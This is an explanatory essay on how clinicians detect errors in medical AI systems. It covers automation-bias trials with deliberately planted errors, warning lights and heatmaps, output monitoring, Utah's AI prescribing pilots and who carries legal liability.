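The order has limits as a guide for hospitals. No design removes every error from a statistical model, and many safeguards work only if someone notices them. A well-designed drill may therefore do more good than a badly designed warning light.

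Improving the software can also be the wrong remedy. Habli and colleagues note that older systems without AI already identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always step up treatment in response. If that is why treatment is delayed, more accurate alerts will help little.

### A traffic light from three other models

The Pakistani group that showed how planted errors mislead trained physicians has since tested a protective measure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

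The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations either alone or with two kinds of warning. One gave ChatGPT's overall accuracy on benchmark tests. The other gave an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who got the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

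If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain was about 15 points in each. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points across all six cases, so the warnings may have offset roughly half of that drop. This is a rough guess because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The score covers both correct and wrong recommendations, so it already accounts for any harm the warnings did by making physicians doubt good advice. But half of the recommendations were wrong, which makes any warning look useful. If a warning light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones, then 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors would produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. Physicians would learn that most red lights are false alarms, as nurses do with sepsis alerts.

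The traffic light could also fail without warning. Models from different developers learn from much of the same medical literature, and if all three share a gap in knowledge with ChatGPT, the light will be green beside a wrong answer. A physician might then check less than if there were no light.

The trial cannot show which of the two warnings helped. Because everyone in it was trained, it also cannot show whether a warning could replace training. It does give hospitals a reason to ask suppliers for such warnings, and to test them on sets of cases where errors are as rare as in practice.

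### Why explanations failed in one experiment and heatmaps helped in another

Showing clinicians the AI's reasons, which many designers hoped would help them catch more errors, made no clear difference in a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues. The 457 American hospital clinicians in the study diagnosed the cause of sudden breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in very old patients. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points when the model also showed a picture of the areas behind its prediction. This difference could easily be due to chance.

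AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer study with a more encouraging result. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI system's recommended category, and with the recommendation plus a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

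| Wrong recommendation | Readers followed it, without heatmap | Readers followed it, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Shown after a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appeared to halve the number of biased decisions, but almost one in five decisions was still biased. The least experienced readers benefited most, with their rate of biased decisions falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's advice came first.

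The heatmaps may have helped less than this suggests. All six radiologists used them last, after reading the same mammograms twice, though with at least a month between sessions. The researchers' statistical model also gives a smaller effect, a 44% reduction in the odds of following wrong advice, compared with 62% from the raw numbers in the first row. On the other hand, radiologists often differ by one category without any AI, so some of the remaining "biased" decisions may have been ordinary disagreement.

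The two studies' results probably also differ because of how the heatmaps were produced, which matters more for hospitals. Pesapane's team seem to have changed only the recommended category, not the heatmap. If so, the heatmap still reflected the model's original judgement and could contradict the false recommendation. In Jabbour's experiment, the heatmap came from the same biased model as the wrong answer. Clinicians had to work out from it that the model was relying on the wrong features, which is much harder. A real model that misreads a scan will normally produce its heatmap from the same misreading, so Jabbour's result may be closer to what happens on a ward.

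The readers also had different skills, since breast radiologists read mammograms routinely and most of Jabbour's participants were not radiologists. The traffic light was easier to use than either kind of picture, because it gave users a second opinion and did not require them to interpret the first model's reasoning. A fair comparison would test the same clinicians on the same errors with each kind of help.

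Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists should first read each image unaided and record their impression. Their figures offer little support for this, because readers followed wrong advice almost as often after a first reading as before one. However, the two rates measure slightly different behaviour, and a written record might make readers less willing to change their minds.

### Monitoring that does not wait for someone to notice

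Automatic monitoring software tracks an AI system's inputs, outputs and results and alerts someone when they change. It suits failures that a single nurse cannot see. For example, if the link that carries lactate results breaks overnight, the share of patients with a recent result falls within hours, and software that tracks that share can page an engineer before the morning shift.

Outputs are almost as easy to count. If a sepsis alert normally fires 40 times a day, chance moves the figure by about six in either direction. A rule that reports any day with fewer than 21 alerts would give a false alarm about once in seven years. It would also have a better than even chance of detecting a fault that halved the number of alerts on the first day of the fault. Hospitals would need to adjust the expected number for weekends and flu seasons. Even so, counts like these could have revealed Boston's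 missing reminders years earlier.

Results are the hardest to monitor, because the hospital must find out which patients actually had sepsis. A stable number of alerts can hide dataset shift if the alerts go to the wrong patients. The software therefore depends on staff to record the sepsis cases for which no alert fired.

Pan and colleagues also want institutions to monitor how often clinicians override the AI or bypass its safeguards, and how burdensome clinicians find those safeguards. A sudden rise in overrides could reveal a fault. A low override rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it.

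Monitoring does not protect the patient whose score is wrong today. It also works only if someone is assigned to respond, because if no one reads a message about missing lactates, the failure still goes unnoticed.

### What suspicion costs when the AI is better

It is increasingly doubtful that clinicians are more likely than AI to be right about a diagnosis, as the usual case for vigilance assumes. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study in *Science* by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, which included real cases from the centre's emergency department.

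In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a larger gap. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and decide on a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases that were more typical, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

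At the emergency rate, the AI would give 803 correct diagnoses and 197 wrong ones in 1,000 cases. A physician who rejected half of the wrong diagnoses, and then found the right one in 40% of those cases, would correct about 39 errors. If the physician also replaced 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses with wrong ones, that would add about 40 errors. The clinicians in Choudhury's experiment rejected 16.5% of correct recommendations, so even good error detection could leave patients worse off.

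This argument has force, but it depends on what the AI is compared with. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases, and the study compared the AI with neither. The simulation also left out how ill a patient looks at the bedside. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their standard treatment. That study should show more about how well the system works when patients forget symptoms or answer a different question from the one asked.

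Suspicion of AI has a downside even when the system is simple. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, so a doctor using an ordinary chatbot may already face this problem.

High average accuracy does not prevent malfunctions. A model that diagnoses better than any doctor on the ward will still go wrong if it receives another patient's blood results. As models improve, it makes sense for staff to spend less effort second-guessing the diagnosis and more checking that the system had complete data for the right patient, including any important facts that can only be learned at the bedside. A junior nurse can check this without being better at diagnosis than the AI. No trial has compared training staff to make these checks with training them in general scepticism.

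### Utah's gradual withdrawal of physician review

Habli and colleagues describe an arrangement called "decision referral", in which the AI decides the cases where it is highly certain, nobody rechecks those decisions, and clinicians decide the rest. Utah is testing a similar arrangement.

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% at random after that (Zinsmaster, 2026, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought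 31% of the referred cases did not need a physician.

The reviewers judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could notice a missing blood test but not a side effect the patient never mentioned to the chatbot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state's medical licensing board had asked for the pilot to stop, and that its chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". The state replied that a physician was still reviewing every decision. It later dropped two drugs from the list.

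In October a second company, Nolla Health, began issuing new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before these go to the pharmacy and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, then check a sample of at least 10% (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who should not have the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

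Loosening review when the evidence supports it is better than keeping a review that people stop taking seriously. But 100 patients provide little evidence. An AI whose prescriptions physicians would reject 8% of the time still has about an 18% chance of passing the 95% test. If ten of the 100 patients should not have the drug, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients has about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

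Physicians who see the AI's prescription before they judge it may agree with it because of automation bias, even when it is wrong, and the state would count that agreement as a reason to reduce oversight. To avoid this, physicians could choose a treatment for a sample of patients without seeing the AI's choice, and someone else could compare the two.

Acne creams are a sensible place to start with AI prescribing, since their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Pan and colleagues would still object, because under their framework AI should never select a treatment without a physician's decision. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards expected of a human prescriber.

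Unlike most hospital systems, the Nolla pilot identifies AI-initiated prescriptions in the prescription record, so pharmacists don't have to rely on an email they may have missed. It is unknown whether they check these prescriptions more carefully.

### Clinicians as the people who take the blame

Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes it. In the last stage, a prescription could carry a physician's name without any physician having read it. The state has agreed not to enforce certain professional rules against the company and its affiliated clinicians, but Holland & Knight point out that the agreement does not protect them from liability or change the standard of care.

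Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, have a name for this position. A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine, and a "liability sink" absorbs legal blame for a system it does not control. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at hospitals in Bradford, declares "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. (Habli is an author of this article too, and Lawton of the other one, so they represent a single school of thought.)

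In England, NHS guidance says that a healthcare professional must make the final decision. An injured patient could sue the software company, but would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque product. English product liability law dates from 1987 and seems not to cover software supplied without hardware. Suing the clinician for negligence is easier because it needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer normally pays and has enough money to do so. A clinician who is held liable can seek a contribution from the company, but faces the same problems of proof, and the company may have excluded such claims in its contract.

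Lawton and colleagues dispute the view that clinicians lose little if the hospital pays. They argue that the hospital pays only because the law has first found the clinician at fault. Clinicians involved in an incident can also suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, and may find it harder to recover if nobody can explain what the AI did.

Another reply is that negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, so a court that applied the law properly should not blame a nurse who could not have seen that an alert was failing. This is right in principle, but hindsight makes errors look obvious. If a patient was grey and confused by evening, a normal score at noon can look absurd. Habli and colleagues also warn that people may blame clinicians even for stopping an AI from doing something unusual, so overruling it is not guaranteed to protect them.

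Clinicians should still bear some responsibility. A doctor who signs a scribe's note without reading it has failed at something well within their control. Pan and colleagues sensibly propose dividing accountability in proportion to control. Physicians would answer for their judgement of the individual case, institutions for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and its known limitations.

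Lawton and colleagues discuss several ways to get closer to this. Clinicians and software companies could share risk through an insurance pool. Lawmakers could extend product liability to software, as the EU has done in a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Designers could also have the AI predict the effects of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that clinicians make a decision they understand. That last idea might reduce blame without reducing error, because a wrong prediction can mislead people as easily as a wrong recommendation.

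### Whether training protects staff or exposes them

Hospitals have some legal reason to train staff to recognise AI failures. Lawton and colleagues note that patients may be able to claim directly against a hospital for systemic negligence, for instance over how it trained staff to use the technology. A hospital that had not trained its nurses would also have a weak case for blaming them when they missed a failure.

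When a hospital trains staff to recognise AI failures, it also creates an attendance record that makes it easier to blame them for those failures. For example, a nurse might complete a half-hour online module with one slide on missed sepsis cases. If the sepsis alert then fails to go off for a septic patient, the hospital can argue that the nurse knew this could happen, although the module probably didn't make the failure any easier to notice.

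A hospital that wanted training to protect its staff could state in writing which failures it does not expect them to detect, such as a gradual loss of accuracy, and who is responsible for those. It could also give staff written authority to act on the failures it does teach them to recognise, such as the right to withhold fluids until a doctor comes. These documents would not bind a court, but they would be evidence of what a reasonable nurse could have known and done.

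Results from staged failures could protect staff as well. If one in five well-trained nurses misses a silent alert in a drill, it is hard to call a nurse careless for missing the same failure on a busy night. The hospital would also learn, before any patient came to harm, that it needed another safeguard.
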